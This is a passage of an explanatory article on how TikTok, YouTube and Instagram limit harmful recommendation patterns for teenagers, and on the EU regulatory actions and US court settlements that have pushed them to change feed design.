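The list does not include sadness or loneliness, which TikTok had named two years earlier. For the most serious material of that kind, YouTube relies on removing videos that break its rules on eating disorders and showing a full-page panel with helplines to people who search for certain terms about suicide or self-harm. Neither measure would cover a run of gloomy videos that break no rule.

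### How much a limit on repetition can do

Neither company has published the details of its limits, but the general method is to score every video as before, then skip any that would place too many from a listed category close together.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user lingers on sad videos so reliably that the recommender scores 40 of them above everything else available, but the platform allows at most one video it recognizes as sad in every four.

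| | Sad videos among the next 20 |
|---|---|
| No limit | 20 |
| Limit, and the classifier recognizes all 40 | 5 |
| Limit, and the classifier recognizes 28 of the 40 | 17 |

In the last case the user gets five recognized sad videos and all 12 that the classifier missed, because the system treats those as ordinary videos and they have the highest scores. Even with a classifier that recognizes 70 percent of the category, the limit replaces only three of this user's 20 videos. The limit exists mainly for the few people whose interests are this narrow.

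A limit on the share of sad videos in a feed doesn't limit how many a person sees. Under a limit of one video in four, someone who watches 200 in an evening can still see 50 sad ones.

### Instagram's Teen Accounts

Meta took a broader approach on Instagram with Teen Accounts, launched in 2024, which apply protections to teenagers automatically. Meta (2026) says the current version makes teenagers' accounts private by default, restricts contact from suspicious adults, and puts teenagers into a "13+" content setting based partly on film ratings. According to The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement*, Meta said in May 2026 that it had enrolled hundreds of millions of teenagers across Instagram, Facebook and Messenger.

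The content setting restricts which posts a teenager can see. As far as Meta has described it, the setting does not change how Instagram ranks the remaining posts, so it too is an exception to the old objective. It also does not address repeated exposure to similar videos, the problem TikTok and YouTube were working on. Like a film rating, the setting applies to each item separately, so a diet video that would be allowed on its own is still allowed when it is the thirtieth that day.

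### What researchers found with test accounts

The published tests of TikTok had discouraging results. Common Sense Media's *Recommended Content in TikTok* summarizes two of them. In December 2022, a year after TikTok's announcement, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that TikTok had recommended suicide-related content to its new test accounts within 2.6 minutes and eating-disorder content within 8 minutes. The human rights organization Amnesty International found in its own test that videos about mental health problems filled over half of the feed within minutes. In one hour, TikTok recommended several videos that romanticized, normalized or encouraged suicide.

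The Center's figures are weak evidence of whether TikTok's limit worked, because they measure how soon the first harmful video appeared, and a rule against runs of similar videos would still allow one. Amnesty's result is more relevant, since a feed that is more than half about mental health struggles is what TikTok had said it was trying to prevent. But neither test has a comparison from before December 2021, so the limit might have improved a feed that was once worse.

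Later evidence supports the same conclusion. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026), an article about Amnesty's research, reports that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. It also cites a warning from the Molly Rose Foundation that risks to children on TikTok had increased between 2023 and 2025. Amnesty's result applies to children who engage with videos about mental health and doesn't show what an average teenager sees, though these limits aren't meant for the average teenager.

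TikTok has repeatedly disputed such findings and pointed to its Community Guidelines and the tools it gives users. The guidelines are a weak defense because TikTok said in 2021 that these videos could do harm without breaking its policies.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specify what their recommenders must optimize. The platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what someone will like.

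An EU official said that only 0.2 percent of TikTok's users choose the alternative feed, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026), a report in Armenian. Any protection for everyone else has to come from the duty to reduce risk.

The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. Two years later it issued preliminary findings, which are formal accusations that a company can answer before the Commission decides. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system" as addictive features. TikTok already set a one-hour daily limit for users aged 13 to 17, but Euronews (2026) reports that the Commission considered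 the warnings "easy to dismiss". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a TikTok spokesperson who called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

In July 2026 the Commission made similar accusations against Facebook and Instagram. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as an order to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion. But the Commission's findings are preliminary here too, so Meta does not yet have to change anything.

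### A demand to stop counting viewing time

In November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to assess and reduce the "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed shows people more and more of whatever they interact with, even when that is content about sadness, isolation or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). One official told reporters that this was the first time the Commission had directly addressed recommendation based on engagement. Another said it had focused on mental health rather than radicalization because the evidence on mental health was strongest.

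Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that the Commission thinks TikTok's efforts to diversify recommendations don't sufficiently reduce how often people see similar videos. The Commission also thinks the "not interested" button may not do enough, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to what people say they want to avoid. It suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly.

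An invented example shows why viewing time matters so much. TikTok's real formula is not public, but suppose the score is:

score = predicted seconds of viewing − (w × chance that the user presses "not interested")

Here w is the weight on the button, set at 50.

| | Predicted viewing | Chance of "not interested" | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video about loneliness | 40 seconds | 0.30 | 25 | −15 |
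| Cooking video | 15 seconds | 0.02 | 14 | −1 |

The loneliness video ranks first even though the model predicts a 30 percent chance that the viewer will explicitly reject it. TikTok could reverse the order by raising w above about 89 or by removing viewing time from the score.

Dropping viewing time would change the recommender's objective, and it is the only measure for young users that would alter how TikTok scores every video for every person. It might not be enough, because the Commission's account of the problem includes likes as well as viewing, and a teenager who likes sad videos would presumably keep receiving them. TikTok would also need another way to detect misleading videos that people abandon. Detecting such videos was one of YouTube's reasons for adopting watch time in 2012.

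TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The Commission must now consider TikTok's reply and consult a board of national regulators. It can then issue a binding decision and fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission could also accept changes offered by TikTok, as it did in an earlier case about advertising transparency. The November accusation was the Commission's fifth against TikTok for breaking EU rules, and it had not yet fined the company.

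Dittmer blames the slow pace on the design of the Act, which sets no clear standards and leaves regulators to prove that a company's measures are inadequate. She wants two proposed EU laws, the Kids Act and the Digital Fairness Act, to shift that burden to companies and require feeds to use stated preferences by default.

### Verdicts and settlements in the United States

American courts have moved faster, although they have mostly awarded money. The Los Angeles jury that heard Goodrow's testimony in early 2026 found Meta liable for $4.2 million and Google for $1.8 million, and Meta is appealing. DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* adds that New Mexico had won judgments of more than $900 million against Meta in a child endangerment case, and that Meta is challenging those too. Another New Mexico judgment, for $25 billion, concerns data privacy.

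The case with the greatest effect on the product was settled before a verdict. Four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, on behalf of a larger group. They alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep children using them compulsively, and had hidden the risks. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to about $17 billion over ten years. The company admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). PPC Land (2026) reports that the judge entered the agreement as a binding judgment the same day and gave Meta six months, until late February 2027, to make the product changes.

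Most of the terms concern time and notifications. Meta will limit users under 18 to two hours a day across both apps and block them from most features between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta will also hide the number of likes by default. None of these rules changes the order of posts in the feed.

One term does concern ranking. Teenagers will be able to make a non-personalized feed their default, and a supervising parent can require it. Meta will remind teenagers of the option from time to time. Business Standard's editorial *Terms of engagement* (2026) calls this the most important change and expects a "tectonic shift" if Meta has to abandon engagement ranking for its most committed users.

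But Meta can keep the personalized feed as the default for teenagers, and most people don't change defaults. The 0.2 percent figure from TikTok is one indication of this. Another is an internal Meta document from the Los Angeles trial, which showed that only 1.1 percent of teenage users had turned on Meta's existing daily time limit. The states seem to have learned from that when they made the new time limit automatic, but they accepted an opt-out for the personalized feed.

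The agreement may at least produce better evidence. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years, and Meta will share data from consenting users with a new research foundation. Teenagers whom Meta mistakes for adults get none of the protections, and the auditor must also confirm that Meta makes this mistake with no more than 3 percent of users aged 13 to 15 and no more than 10 percent of those aged 16 and 17.

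About 30 percent of the settlement money depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits and making matching payments. Meta's own daily limit will fall to one hour if its competitors agree. Nikolas Guggenberger, a law professor, told Engadget that this gives Meta and the states a shared interest in pressing the other companies (*Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*).

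TikTok settled with Alabama alone about a month later. It agreed to pay $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other states also settle. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls TikTok's product commitments "pretty weak" compared with Meta's, though some of the language is identical. She also objects that states are using private agreements to obtain rules that the First Amendment would not let them pass as laws, and that the young people who will live under those rules have had no chance to challenge them.

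Child-safety advocates were more positive about the Meta agreement. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media said it was imperfect but included many of the protections her organization had been fighting for (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*).

### State laws that change the default

As written, the laws that California and New York passed in 2024 go further than the settlements. They bar platforms from giving minors a feed personalized from their data unless a parent consents, whereas Meta's settlement leaves the personalized feed on until somebody turns it off. The laws remove most personalized ranking for minors and leave feeds that a platform might order by time, but they don't specify a better objective either.

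In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's SB 976 stand against a challenge from NetChoice, a technology trade group. Meta filed its own suit in November 2025, arguing that the law's limits on personalized feeds violate the First Amendment (Meta, 2025). New York's SAFE for Kids Act takes effect 180 days after the state attorney general issues final rules, which were still in draft at the end of 2025.

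### What the changes cost

None of the three companies' announcements estimates how much the teenage protections reduced use or revenue. Most of the available figures are penalties. Meta expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 for its settlement. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) compares the full $17 billion with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Spread over ten years, the payments come to less than 1 percent of that revenue a year.

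Meta left the rest of its financial guidance unchanged, but this is only weak evidence that it expected to lose little from teenagers spending less time on its apps. It issued the guidance in July 2026 and had until February 2027 to make the product changes, so the guidance probably covered little of the period after the changes. Meta did acknowledge a competitive risk when it wrote that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another".

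In Meta's 2020 experiments, mostly chronological feeds cut time spent by 10 to 20 percent. This is the closest thing to an estimate of how the California and New York laws might affect teenagers' use, but the experiments were not specific to teenagers, whose use might fall by more or less.
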